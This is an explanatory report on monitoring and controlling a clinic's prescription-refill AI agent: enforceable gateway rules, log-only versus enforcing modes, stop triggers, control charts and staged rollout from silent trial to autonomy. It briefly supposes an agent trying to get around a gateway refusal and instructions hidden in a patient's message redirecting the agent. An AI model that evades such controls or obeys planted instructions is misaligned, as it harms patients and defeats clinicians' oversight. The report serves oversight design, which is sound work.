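*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

Ten rules that each return 5% give a combined score of about 40%. A clinic that blocks anything above 30% would stop a renewal that no single rule rated as risky. Adding a rule can therefore change what the existing rules block. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running each new rule in a flag-only mode on a representative sample before enforcing it.

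The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. In its example software, the scores are severity ratings that nobody has checked against real violation rates, so the formula's output is not yet a true probability. Most rules a clinic needs have a yes-or-no answer, which avoids much of this problem.

### Which rules software can enforce

Some rules are too vague for a gateway to apply. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes six criteria for deciding whether software can enforce a rule while the agent is running. The table applies them to two rules a clinic might want for the refill agent.

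| Criterion | "Don't renew a drug that the chart lists as stopped" | "Renew only if the drug still suits the patient" |
|---|---|---|
| Must the control act before the harm? | Yes | Yes |
| Can software see what it needs in advance? | Yes, in the medication list | Only partly, because the patient may not have reported side effects |
| Can someone write it as a precise rule? | Yes | No |
| How much judgment does it take? | Little | A lot |
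| Is a mistake hard to undo? | Yes, once the patient has taken the drug | Yes, for the same reason |
| Will the log show clearly whether the rule worked? | Yes | No, because clinicians may disagree |

Both rules matter equally to the patient, but only the first belongs in the gateway. The second needs a clinician, and Koch makes human review the default for ambiguous decisions with serious consequences. In Koch's example of a purchasing agent, software can require a person to approve any purchase above €5,000, but it can't reliably decide whether the agent has ranked suppliers fairly.

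A measurable rule, such as requiring a potassium result below a set value, is good but covers only part of the vague rule it would replace. A patient with normal potassium may have become pregnant since the last visit, which is a reason to stop lisinopril. Koch warns against narrowing a broad requirement into a misleading shortcut. The danger here is that the clinic sees the potassium rule working and stops reviewing renewals.

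Koch also asks that each rule list the evidence it will produce and the person who owns it. Nobody has yet tested this proposed method on deployed agents, but trying it during a design review takes little effort.

### Log-only and enforcing settings in AgentCore

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers controls closer to what a clinic needs. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, March 2026) announced controls that run at a gateway. Staff can write a rule in ordinary language, and the software converts it to Cedar, a language for access rules.

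AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two settings. Each rule is either ACTIVE or LOG_ONLY, and the policy engine that holds the rules is set to either ENFORCE or LOG_ONLY. The engine's setting takes precedence, so a rule marked ACTIVE blocks nothing if the engine is in LOG_ONLY. An administrator who looks only at the list of rules could then believe that patients have a protection they lack.

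Both settings enforce by default, the opposite of ServiceNow's default. A hospital that uses both products without changing the defaults will have one control that blocks and one that sends emails. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* advises customers to test rules in LOG_ONLY first, to avoid unintended denials. AWS describes no warning mode between logging and enforcing, so a clinic that wanted one would have to build its own alert from the system's measurements.

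Two of those measurements already record what a rule would have blocked. The first counts the requests on which a log-only rule fired, and the second counts "decision flips", the requests whose outcome the rule would have changed. Suppose the clinic is testing a potassium rule and already blocks renewals of stopped drugs. If a patient with high potassium requests a stopped drug, the request adds only to the first count, because the gateway would have refused it anyway.

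AWS treats a sustained zero in decision flips as a sign that enforcing the rule won't block current traffic. In a clinic, a zero could also mean that the rule isn't working, for example because a potassium rule can't read the laboratory's new format. Before trusting a zero, the clinic should send a request for a fictitious patient with a dangerous potassium result and check that the rule would have refused it.

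### Moving a rule from monitoring to enforcing

A monitor-only log can be a good preview of what enforcement would block. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) compared a fixed, rule-based check run on completed records with the same check run in a simulation before each action. The decisions were identical on all 2,975 tool calls. But the clinic can't tell from the log whether the agent would accept a refusal or try to get around it, and will learn that only after blocking starts.

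The log also doesn't show whether the rule was right, so clinicians have to judge a sample. Suppose the clinic tests a rule that blocks lisinopril renewals when the potassium result is too high or too old. Over ten working days the agent handles 2,000 requests of all kinds, and the rule would have blocked 60. Clinicians review all 60 and agree with 45. The other 15 would have been wrong, perhaps because another laboratory had a recent normal result. Enforcing the rule would wrongly delay one or two patients a day.

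Misses are harder to count because they are somewhere among the 1,940 requests that the rule would have let through. If clinicians review a random 300 of these and find three that the rule should have stopped, the best estimate is that 1% of the 1,940 are misses, or about 19. The rule would then catch 45 of roughly 64 bad renewals, or 70%. Because this estimate rests on only three cases, its 95% confidence interval is wide. It runs from 0.2% to 2.9%, or 4 to 56 misses, so the rule could catch between 45% and 92% of bad renewals. Even if the clinicians found no misses in the sample, up to about 1% of the unreviewed requests could still be bad.

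The reviewers should see flagged and unflagged requests mixed together and unlabeled, so that the rule's result doesn't influence their judgment. For rules that produce a score, AWS suggests sampling from the high, low and ambiguous middle ranges. Reviewers find difficult cases faster this way, but the clinic must then weight each group by its share of all requests to estimate an overall rate.

The agent still acts in monitor-only mode, so if the clinic runs the test this way, the 45 renewals that clinicians later judge dangerous will already have gone to the pharmacy. A nurse therefore needs to read the log every day and call those patients. It is safer to collect the log earlier, during the silent trial or while doctors still sign every renewal, because the clinic can then find both the rule's mistakes and the agent's before they reach a patient.

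The clinic can then enforce the rule for one class of action, such as sending blood-pressure renewals, and for the matching chart entries. Staff should watch how the agent reacts to refusals before enforcing the rule for other drugs. If wrongful blocks are more common than the sample suggested, an administrator can return a rule to LOG_ONLY in AWS's system without deleting it, and the change takes effect within seconds. Each rule under test needs a date by which its owner must enforce it, change it or drop it. Otherwise it may stay in monitor-only mode because nobody has made a decision.

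### Delayed care and harm allowed

Wrongful blocks can delay treatment a patient needs. The clearest evidence comes from a trial of software that doctors use to order drugs, which began in 2006 at two hospitals in Philadelphia. According to Penn Medicine, Brian Strom and his colleagues tested a "nearly hard stop" on ordering warfarin, a blood thinner, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that raises the risk of bleeding. The software blocked the order unless the clinician certified, through a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

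The researchers randomized nearly 2,000 clinicians to this block or to the hospitals' usual intervention by a pharmacist. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of alerts with the block, compared with 13.5% without it. The review board had initially rejected the study because the block seemed so obviously better that a control group would be unethical. The board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the blocking group had gone without one of the drugs when they needed it. None were harmed, and the hospitals went back to a phone call from a pharmacist.

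The blocking group had four delays among 194 alerts, or about one in 50. The trial measured what clinicians ordered, not how many patients bled, so it can't show whether the block did more good than harm overall. It does show that a sensible rule about a real danger can delay necessary treatment. An agent could make this worse. The doctors in Philadelphia knew that the computer had blocked their order, but when a gateway blocks the refill agent, no clinician may know unless the system notifies one.

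Controls on AI agents misfire at widely different rates. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models on simulated tasks and found that silent monitoring didn't detectably change the models' behavior, that blocking reduced data leaks, and that 3.8% of legitimate runs tripped the rules. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites monitors that caught most attacks but also fired on 29.3% of harmless runs. Neither rate comes from a clinic, but at the refill agent's volume they would mean about 8 and 59 wrongful interruptions a day. If a nurse needs three minutes for each interruption, that would take under half an hour a day at the lower rate and about three hours at the higher one.

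A simple calculation helps to decide whether a block is worthwhile. Let *p* be the share of blocks that are right, *H* the harm from letting a bad renewal through, and *D* the harm from delaying a good one. Blocking does more good than harm when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*

The potassium rule was right 75% of the time, so blocking is worthwhile unless a delay is more than three times as harmful as a bad renewal. A delay is very unlikely to be that harmful for someone with a week of lisinopril left, but it could be if a rule holds up insulin for a patient on their last dose. The clinic should therefore set the mode by drug and take into account how many days' supply the patient has left.

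A quick way around the block reduces *D*. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* cites a hard stop on duplicate laboratory tests that doctors could override by calling the laboratory. They overrode only 3% of alerts, and the hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, not counting the doctors' time on the phone. Delaying a repeat test is usually safer than delaying a drug, so the low override rate may not carry over to refills. The equivalent for the refill agent is to send each blocked request straight to a nurse, with urgent ones first. The patient then waits for the nurse's review instead of finding out at the pharmacy that nothing has arrived.

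For some rules the answer is clear enough that the clinic shouldn't wait for a log. These are precise, the software can check them in advance, and a wrongful block costs little as long as a nurse picks up the request. The refill agent could start with these in enforcing mode:

- Open only the charts of patients with a request in the agent's queue.
- Renew existing prescriptions only, with no new drugs or changes of dose.
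- Don't renew anything that the current chart, not a saved copy, lists as stopped.
- Don't send the same renewal twice in a day.

Rules about unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in approvals, need more testing than explicit rules because a busy Monday can look like a fault. *RATION* (2026) describes a system that also treats the two differently. It immediately blocks actions that break explicit rules, but when the agent's activity passes a threshold, it only holds the action and prompts the agent to reconsider. It then raises the threshold by half to avoid repeated interruptions.

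A clinic should be wary of copying the second part. An agent that has misread a potassium result will probably misread it again when asked to reconsider. The rising threshold is also a problem, because a limit of 30 renewals an hour would reach 101 after three interruptions, about four times the agent's normal pace. The clinic could instead hold the renewals for a nurse and keep the limit unchanged until someone finds out why the agent reached it.

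## What conditions should trigger a stop?

A trigger condition is an event or measured threshold that causes a warning or a stop. Some triggers need only one event, such as the refill agent sending one patient's prescription under another patient's name. Others need days of evidence, because an agent that averages four errors a day will sometimes make seven even when nothing has changed.

Whether software should stop the agent without waiting for a person depends mainly on how much harm the agent could do while the person decides. It also depends on how reliably the software can recognize the problem, since a mistaken stop gives staff 25 extra requests an hour. The table sorts the refill agent's triggers on that basis.

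| Trigger | Evidence needed | Automatic response | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden event, such as data leaving the system | One event | Block the call, and stop the agent if the breach is serious | When the agent can resume |
| Missing input | One event | Hold the request | Whether the data feed is broken |
| Changed model version | One event | Limit the agent to drafting | Whether the new version passes its tests |
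| Sudden jump in errors or volume | Minutes or hours | Stop sending prescriptions and writing to the chart | What went wrong |
| Slow rise in errors or overrides | Days or weeks | Alert a named person | Whether to stop |
| Drift in inputs or patient mix | Days or weeks | Alert a named person | Whether the agent is still accurate |
| Report from staff or a patient | One credible report | None | Whether to pause first and investigate afterward |

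There is little published evidence on how well such triggers work for AI in live use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 and found 18 eligible studies, only some of which monitored a working system. It classed the language-model studies as evidence about safety before deployment. It did not systematically search preprints or hospitals' own reports, so hospitals may know more than the journals show. Most of the evidence below comes from older software that shows alerts to clinicians.

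### Events that need no statistics

The gateway can detect many forbidden events without evaluating the agent's reasoning. For example, it can compare the patient on the prescription with the patient who made the request, and check the drug against a list of controlled drugs, such as opioids.

If the agent renews a controlled drug and the prescription reaches the pharmacy, the agent should be stopped automatically. Both the agent and the gateway that should have blocked the renewal have failed, so the clinic can't rely on either for the next request. A separate check of the pharmacy network's records has to detect the failure and trigger the stop. A blocked attempt doesn't always justify a stop, because patients will sometimes ask for a controlled drug, and the gateway can block the renewal and pass the request to a nurse.

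Tool calls outside the agent's scope also vary in seriousness. A model may call a tool that doesn't exist, which does no harm. A call to a real system unrelated to refills is more worrying, because someone may have hidden instructions in a patient's message, and it should stop the agent. Any sign that patient data is leaving the system should also stop the agent, because nobody can retrieve the data and the next call may send more.

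For near misses, a simple count may be enough. *Automated detection of hospital outbreaks*, a systematic review, describes one hospital rule that raises an alarm after three infections in two weeks on the same ward. Similarly, the clinic could call a person if the agent is blocked from acting on the wrong patient three times in two weeks. Experts chose the infection threshold by judgment, and the clinic would have to choose its own the same way.

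Missing inputs and changed versions are useful triggers because they can appear before any patient is harmed. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues) analyzed 68 faults in alert software at 14 American sites. Ten arose because someone had introduced a new code or term and nobody had updated the rule that depended on it. Another six came from changed values, and four from outside services that failed. In one example, a rule expects a number for potassium but receives "specimen hemolyzed", meaning that blood cells in the sample had burst.

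Errors in drug lists cause similar problems. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults involving how a patient takes a drug. A common cause was a list that included forms of a drug that don't reach the bloodstream. A refill agent with such a list might apply the rules for steroid tablets to a steroid cream.

The clinic can hold any request with a missing result, an unfamiliar code or an unexpected unit. Ordinary code, not the model, should make this check. If the laboratory changes its potassium format, the first lisinopril request affected is held and goes to a nurse. If a third of the morning's lisinopril requests are held for the same reason, the data feed is probably faulty, and the clinic should stop all lisinopril renewals until someone fixes it.

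A new model version can change the agent's behavior even when every input is normal. The gateway should compare the version in use with the one the clinic tested and limit the agent to drafting if they differ. EHR upgrades deserve the same caution. In a survey reported in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016), 18 of 29 chief medical information officers said an upgrade had contributed to a fault in their alerts.

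### A control chart for the refill agent

Error rates need a way to separate a real change from an unlucky day. A control chart plots a measurement over time and draws limits around its normal range. Suppose clinicians fully review all 200 of the refill agent's daily actions and normally find errors in 2%, or four a day. If errors occur independently, the standard deviation of the daily count is

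√(200 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 1.98

The usual limit is three standard deviations above the average, which here is 4 + 3 × 1.98, or 9.9. The chart therefore signals on any day with ten or more errors, an error rate of at least 5%.

If the true error rate doubles to 4%, the agent makes eight errors on an average day, still under the limit. It reaches ten on about 28% of days, so the chart takes about three and a half days to signal, and the agent makes about 28 errors in that time. While the rate stays at 2%, the agent reaches ten errors by chance on about one working day in 134, or roughly two false alarms a year.

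Reviewing fewer actions makes the chart much weaker, and no formula can make up for the missing data. If clinicians check only ten of the 200 daily actions, the limit is two errors. After the error rate doubles, they find two or more on only 6% of days, so the chart takes an average of 17 working days to signal the change, and the agent makes about 138 errors by then. The chart also gives a false alarm about every 62 days.

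The clinic should count errors throughout the day rather than waiting until evening. If a fault makes half of the agent's renewals wrong and reviewers keep pace with the agent, they will find the tenth error after about 50 minutes, while a count at the end of the day would find about 100. The tenth error should automatically stop the agent from sending or recording renewals, because an error rate that high does a lot of damage in the time it takes to find a manager.

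Volume also needs a limit, but a higher one than you might expect. If requests arrive at random at an average of 25 an hour, more than 30 will arrive in about one hour in seven. A cap of 30 is reasonable for slowing the agent down, but a stop trigger set at 30 would go off about once a day. A limit of 40 would cause a false alarm about once every three months, or more often if Monday mornings are always busy and the clinic hasn't allowed for that.

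The choice of baseline also matters. *Automated linac downtime tracking across 4 radiation oncology clinics* describes control charts for radiotherapy machines that compare each day with the previous 45. Baselines shorter than 30 days were unstable, and those longer than 60 were less sensitive to lasting changes. A moving baseline suits machines whose schedules change, but it is risky for tracking an agent's errors. If the error rate rises slowly over several months, the baseline rises with it and the chart may never signal. The clinic should set a fixed baseline from a period when clinicians checked every action, and change it only deliberately.

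Tracking clinicians' overrides takes less work than a full review, but override rates are harder to interpret. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), an online guide for academic medical centers, notes that a high override rate can mean that a tool is inaccurate or that it presents accurate results badly. A low rate is also ambiguous, because clinicians may have stopped reading the results. At the 2% baseline, a day with no errors should occur about once every 57 working days, and the chance of two in a row is about one in 3,000. Two such days in a row should prompt a check on the reviewers, perhaps by adding a few known errors to their queue.

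### Detecting a smaller or slower change

A control chart of this kind judges each day separately. If the agent makes seven errors on Monday, nine on Tuesday and eight on Wednesday, the chart never signals, although three such days in a row are suspicious. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, carries the excess forward. With *x* as today's errors and *S* as the running total, the rule is

*S* today = max(0, *S* yesterday + *x* − 6)

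Six is halfway between the normal four errors and the eight that the clinic wants to detect. On an ordinary day the total falls or stays at zero. On those three bad days it rises to 1, then 4, then 6, so a chart with a limit of 5 signals on Wednesday. The table compares limits, calculated for the same 200 reviewed actions a day.

| Chart | Average working days between false alarms at a 2% error rate | Average days to detect a rise to 4% | Errors by then |
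|---|---|---|---|
| Daily limit of 10 errors | 134 | 3.6 | 28 |
| CUSUM, limit 4 | 86 | 2.6 | 21 |
| CUSUM, limit 5 | 189 | 3.1 | 25 |
| CUSUM, limit 6 | 417 | 3.6 | 29 |

A CUSUM with a limit of 5 detects the change sooner than the daily limit and raises fewer false alarms. Lowering the CUSUM's limit to 4 detects the change half a day sooner but more than doubles the false alarms. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends first setting the false-alarm rate the hospital can accept and then choosing the chart that detects important changes fastest. Here the CUSUM's advantage is modest when the error rate doubles. When the rate rises only to 3%, the CUSUM takes nine or ten days to detect the change and the daily limit takes about twelve.

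*Detecting change in comparison to peers in NHS prescribing data* applied a CUSUM to English prescribing, comparing each general practice or local group with all the others. A national guideline change affects all practices at once, so it shouldn't look like a fault in one practice when that practice is compared with its peers. The method detected changes the researchers judged clinically important, but they had not formally assessed whether its alerts were useful. A clinic could similarly compare its agent with staff who handle the same kinds of requests.

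Splitting the data by drug may help more than changing the chart. Suppose the potassium fault adds two dangerous lisinopril renewals a day. That raises the error rate across all 200 actions from 2% to 3%, which the daily limit takes about twelve days to detect. If 20 of the 200 requests are for lisinopril, a separate chart for that drug has a limit of three errors and signals in two or three days, with false alarms about as rare as before. But every chart adds its own false alarms, and ten charts like this would together produce one about every 14 working days.

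A CUSUM signal should usually trigger human review before any stop. When the error rate doubles, the agent makes four extra errors a day, or one every two hours. A pharmacist can spend an hour reading the recent errors without adding much harm, and may find that one patient's faulty record caused most of them.

False alarms do harm even when they don't stop anything, because people learn to ignore them. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that in 2023, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from a widely used sepsis model. Muting repeated alarms can make things worse. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* estimated that muting cut the same model's accuracy to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because muting after early false alarms silenced later alarms that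 came closer to the onset of sepsis. A clinic that mutes its error chart for a week after a false alarm takes a similar risk.

### When the patients change

An agent can become less reliable when its patients or inputs change, even if its software stays the same. The best-documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, because nurses reported that there were too many.

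Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, examined whether the volume of alerts matched the nurses' reports. They collected the model's scores at four health systems, including Michigan, and aligned the data by the date of each system's first COVID-19 case. From three weeks before that case to three weeks after it, daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, while the number of patients fell 35%. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

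The share of patients with an alert also gave an earlier warning than the total number of alerts. One week after the first case, the hospitals had 911 alerts a day, well within the range of the previous two months, so a monitor that counted only alerts would have shown nothing unusual. But the hospitals already had far fewer patients, and the share with an alert had reached 11%, compared with 9–10% before. For the refill agent, the clinic should track errors per request as well as errors per day.

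The study did not measure the model's accuracy, so it can't show that the alerts were wrong. Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, and the patients who remained were sicker, so more of them may have needed an alert. Pausing could still have been sensible, because even accurate alerts are disruptive when nurses have no time to act on them. A stop trigger should therefore account for whether staff can keep up with the work an agent passes to them.

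*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the model's second version on 227,091 hospital stays at four health systems. This version ranked patients by risk fairly well but still produced many false alerts. Its performance also varied a lot between institutions, so a threshold that works at one hospital may be wrong for another.

Drift can also come from a change in hospital policy. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a screen of about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic. One alert, which warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection, began firing much more often in April 2023, around the time Mayo ended universal masking for COVID-19. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change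 to it. The team could see from a chart of the alert's frequency when the change happened, but they needed interviews to explain it.

A drift alarm should therefore prompt a new review of the agent's work, not an automatic stop. The review has to look beyond the overall error rate. El Arab and colleagues cite a study that found clinically meaningful drift without an obvious fall in average performance. They cite another in which a successful model appeared to get worse because staff acted on its warnings and prevented the outcomes it predicted.

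### Who noticed when earlier tools failed

Hospitals have learned of faults in clinical software mainly from users. In the 2016 survey, 24 of the 29 chief medical information officers had learned of faults from users, while only six had found any by reviewing performance reports. The sample was small and not representative, but the larger collection of 68 faults shows a similar pattern. Users reported 37 of them, and reviews of how often alerts fired uncovered 17. Hospitals would probably have found fewer than 17 this way on their own, because the researchers did some of those reviews themselves to look for unknown faults.

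Users notice some kinds of failure much better than others. The 2016 study investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and estimated how many alerts were missing or unnecessary. The counts exceed the number of patients affected because the same alert can fire repeatedly for one person.

| Fault | Duration | Estimated effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder to test thyroid function in patients on amiodarone, a heart drug | More than three years | 9,774 missing alerts | It failed during a demonstration |
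| Reminder to screen two-year-olds for lead | 850 days | 176,708 missing alerts | Researchers saw the gap on a graph |
| Spurious reminders after a software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts | Many users complained immediately |
| Reminder to prescribe drugs such as aspirin, shown for patients already taking them | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts | Users began reporting it almost immediately |

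People complained about extra alerts but did not notice when alerts were missing. In one of the 68 later cases, a hospital received no results for four days from an outside service that judged whether scans were appropriate. Nobody complained, but an automatic monitor caught the fault because the number of alerts had dropped from over 1,000 a day to zero.

The refill agent would have the same weakness, in a more dangerous form. Patients will call the clinic if a renewal never arrives, but they have no reason to complain when they ask for lisinopril and get it, even if their potassium makes the drug unsafe. Reports will mostly reveal delays, so the clinic needs reviews and charts to find bad approvals. It should also treat silence as a warning, including when the potassium rule suddenly stops blocking any renewals.

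A complaint can also reveal harmful advice, if the person who received the advice recognizes the danger. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American nonprofit, withdrew its chatbot Tessa after a user publicized weight-loss advice it had given her, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. Tessa was not an agent, since it could only talk. Its designers had written its responses in advance, but the company that ran it later added generative AI. A rule requiring new tests after any such change might have caught the problem before users did.

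Statistical monitoring can find faults that users miss, but it can also produce many false leads. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) examined five years of data on 226 alerts at Oregon Health & Science University. An expert looking at graphs of the data picked out 21 alerts with odd patterns. Investigation confirmed that four were faults, which neither users nor analysts had noticed. Eight had harmless explanations, and the team couldn't classify the other nine.

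The researchers then tried control charts on the 154 alerts with a stable enough history. The charts flagged 18 of the 19 odd patterns the expert had found, a sensitivity of 95%. They also flagged 44 other alerts, so only 29% of flags matched the expert's choice. Even 29% is generous, because it counts every odd pattern as a success, and at most four of the 62 flagged alerts had confirmed faults. Sixty-two flags over five years is about one a month, which a hospital can manage if an analyst only has to review each flag, but staff would soon have disabled the trigger if every flag had shut down a refill agent.

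### Is detection the hard part?

Some security specialists think kill switches get too much attention. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents* reports that the security company CrowdStrike has released a switch that terminates an agent, prevents it from restarting and cuts off its network access. Ariel Parnes, co-founder of another security company, Mitiga, replied that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time", and proving afterward what the agent did.

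The hospital cases mostly support him. In the slowest design described earlier, a revoked credential might keep working for an hour, but the lead-screening fault lasted 850 days, so faster revocation would have made no difference. The objection is strongest for errors that look like ordinary work, such as a bad lisinopril renewal.

Users of the aspirin reminder reported its fault almost immediately, but the hospital took several weeks to find the cause and fix it. Meanwhile, the software produced about 3,700 unnecessary alerts a day. The hospital could have switched off the reminder before it understood the fault, though it would have lost some useful prompts. Michigan did pause its sepsis alerts because of nurses' reports, and the study published in November 2021 still did not establish whether the alerts had become less accurate. In cases like these, the delay depends on whether someone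 is willing to stop a tool before knowing what is wrong with it.

Staff time also limits detection. If a clinician needs one minute to review each of the refill agent's actions, checking all 200 takes more than three hours a day. That is a large part of the labor the agent was meant to save, so managers will be tempted to cut the reviews to ten a day, which is too few for the control chart to be of much use. The clinic should count review time when it decides whether the agent is worth running.

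*Evaluation and Monitoring* advises institutions to set criteria at deployment for taking a tool offline. For the refill agent, that means writing down the ten-error limit, the CUSUM limit and the list of forbidden events before the agent sends its first prescription. Otherwise the person on duty has to argue for a stop while the agent is still sending renewals.

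## How does an agent move from silent trial to acting alone?

To set the error limits in the previous section, the clinic must know how often the refill agent is normally wrong, which it can learn only while clinicians check all of the agent's work. The clinic can introduce the agent in five stages, giving it more freedom at each one. The agent moves to the next stage only when it meets a written criterion, called a gate, and not just because nobody has complained yet.

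| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on past records | Whether the agent handles known cases, including rare and dangerous ones | Whether live data arrive in time and in the expected form |
| Silent trial | How often the agent and the staff disagree about live requests | What would have happened after the agent acted |
| Drafts for approval | Which errors clinicians correct, and how long checking takes | How the agent would do without them |
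| Action with every case reviewed afterward | Failures at the pharmacy, and whether staff catch errors in time | Very rare errors |
| Action with a sample reviewed | Large changes over weeks or months | Most individual errors |

Past records are inexpensive to use, and they let the clinic pick out requests it might not see again for months, such as one from a patient who has become pregnant while taking lisinopril. They can also make the agent look more capable than it is. If the laboratory filed a potassium result at 16:00, a careless test may let the agent see it when handling a request that arrived at noon. Invented cases fill gaps but tend to be too neat. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians recognized 86% of synthetic visit transcripts when asked to guess whether transcripts were real.

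Once the agent starts drafting renewals for clinicians to approve, the clinicians' edits are evidence of how well it performs. But the finished renewals reflect both the agent's work and the clinician's, so the clinic has to save every original draft.

When the agent acts first and staff review afterward, the main question is whether they find errors in time to correct them. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement "human-on-the-loop" and centers the evaluation of it on that question. For the refill agent, a review at 17:00 is too late for a prescription that the patient collected at 10:00.

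Sampled review saves the most labor but yields the least evidence. If the agent makes one serious error in 1,000 renewals and staff check ten of its 200 daily actions, they will see a serious error about once every 100 working days. The clinic therefore needs to establish that the agent is safe before this stage. From then on, it should also track how much work the agent passes back to staff and whether those are the right cases.

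A clinic does not have to let an agent act alone. Poursoltan and colleagues write that these arrangements need not follow one another and that review before action may remain the right long-term choice for many uses. The refill agent could act alone on blood-pressure drugs while continuing indefinitely to draft insulin renewals for review.

### What silent trials have shown

McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) introduced CANAIRI, an international collaboration developing guidance for silent trials, in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*. They argue that hospitals underuse these trials, which can measure accuracy but also test data security, help set risk thresholds and show whether a tool works equally well for different groups of patients.

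A scoping review by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues, published in *Nature Health*, identified 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries, according to Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*. Adelaide University's own account of the review, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), reports huge variation in how researchers ran the trials and what they measured. Some used measures with no clinical value, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting, which shows the need for guidance. A hospital therefore learns little from a vendor's statement that its agent "passed a silent trial" unless it also knows what the trial measured.

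Silent trials can catch serious failures. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts obstructive hydronephrosis, a blockage that makes a kidney swell, in infants. Its accuracy score fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, on live patients, but no infant's care depended on the faulty version. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the model scored 0.85–0.91 on two further silent datasets.

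A larger example comes from seven NHS hospital trusts in Greater Manchester, which planned to use software to move suspicious chest X-rays up the reporting queue. The software recognizes 124 kinds of finding, and the trusts first had to decide which should count as suspicious. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software ran in shadow mode, with its results hidden from staff, on 13,802 consecutive X-rays that general practitioners had requested in June and July 2024.

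Two months was too short to find out which of those patients had cancer, so the researchers also ran the software on older X-rays from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer and compared three settings.

| Findings that move an X-ray up the queue | Known cancers flagged | Share of all GP X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 18 findings much more common in cancer patients | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| All 41 findings of clinical significance | 97.3% | 37.9% |
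| 32 findings chosen by specialists | 95.9% | 21.6% |

Clinicians from the trusts chose the list of 32 findings. Compared with the shortest list, this one would catch about seven more of an estimated 138 cancers among the 13,802 X-rays, but it would also raise 1,490 more false alarms, or over 200 for each extra cancer. A silent trial is a good way for a hospital to see this kind of trade-off before anyone's care changes.

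The accuracy figures are less informative than they look. The 95.9% comes from the old X-rays, not from the silent trial, and it covers only cancers that a radiologist had already noticed as an abnormality. The researchers also report that 99.95% of unflagged patients would be free of detectable cancer. But they assumed that 1% of patients had a detectable cancer, so software that flagged nobody would score 99%. The study could not show whether patients would get a diagnosis sooner, because nobody acted on the results. Some of the authors worked for the companies that supplied the AI and the imaging platform.

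### Why agents are harder to test silently

The X-ray software's answer on one image has no effect on the next, but the refill agent's actions change what it has to deal with later. Suppose the agent would refuse a lisinopril renewal and message the patient to ask for a blood test. In a silent trial, no message goes out, a nurse renews the drug, and next month's chart reflects the nurse's decision. Researchers can judge the agent's refusal, but they can't see how it would have handled the patient's reply. With each disagreement, the real chart differs more from the one the agent would have created.

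The clinic also has to replace every tool that writes or sends data with a stand-in that records the call and returns a made-up response. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (Ngo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes restricting a tool to read-only access as one of the ordinary software controls on an agent. Read-only credentials would protect patients in a silent trial even if somebody forgot to replace a tool.

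A stand-in that always returns "sent" makes the agent look too reliable, because real systems sometimes fail. In Shah and colleagues' experiments with an agent that turns recorded visits into chart updates, 6.6% of attempts hit at least one technical error, and automatic retries resolved 94% of those. Retrying a draft is harmless, but if a pharmacy's confirmation gets lost, an agent that retries may send the prescription twice. The stand-in should sometimes respond late, return an error or complete only part of a task, such as saving a chart entry but failing to send the prescription.

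Software developers have a separate step for this problem. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* guidance describes four successive steps for giving automated workflows more autonomy.

| GitHub's step | What the workflow may do | Equivalent for the refill agent |
|---|---|---|
| Report-only | Report, without changing anything | List the requests it considers safe to renew |
| Staged | Show the exact changes it would make | Show the prescription and chart entry without sending or saving them |
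| Shadow | Make real changes to a safe, non-production target | Write to a test copy of the EHR and send to a test pharmacy |
| Live | Change the production system directly | Send real prescriptions |

GitHub uses "shadow" to mean nearly the opposite of what it means in a hospital. In Greater Manchester, shadow mode meant the software changed nothing, while GitHub's shadow step lets the workflow make real changes somewhere harmless. A hospital told that an agent has been through shadow testing should ask whether the agent changed anything during the test.

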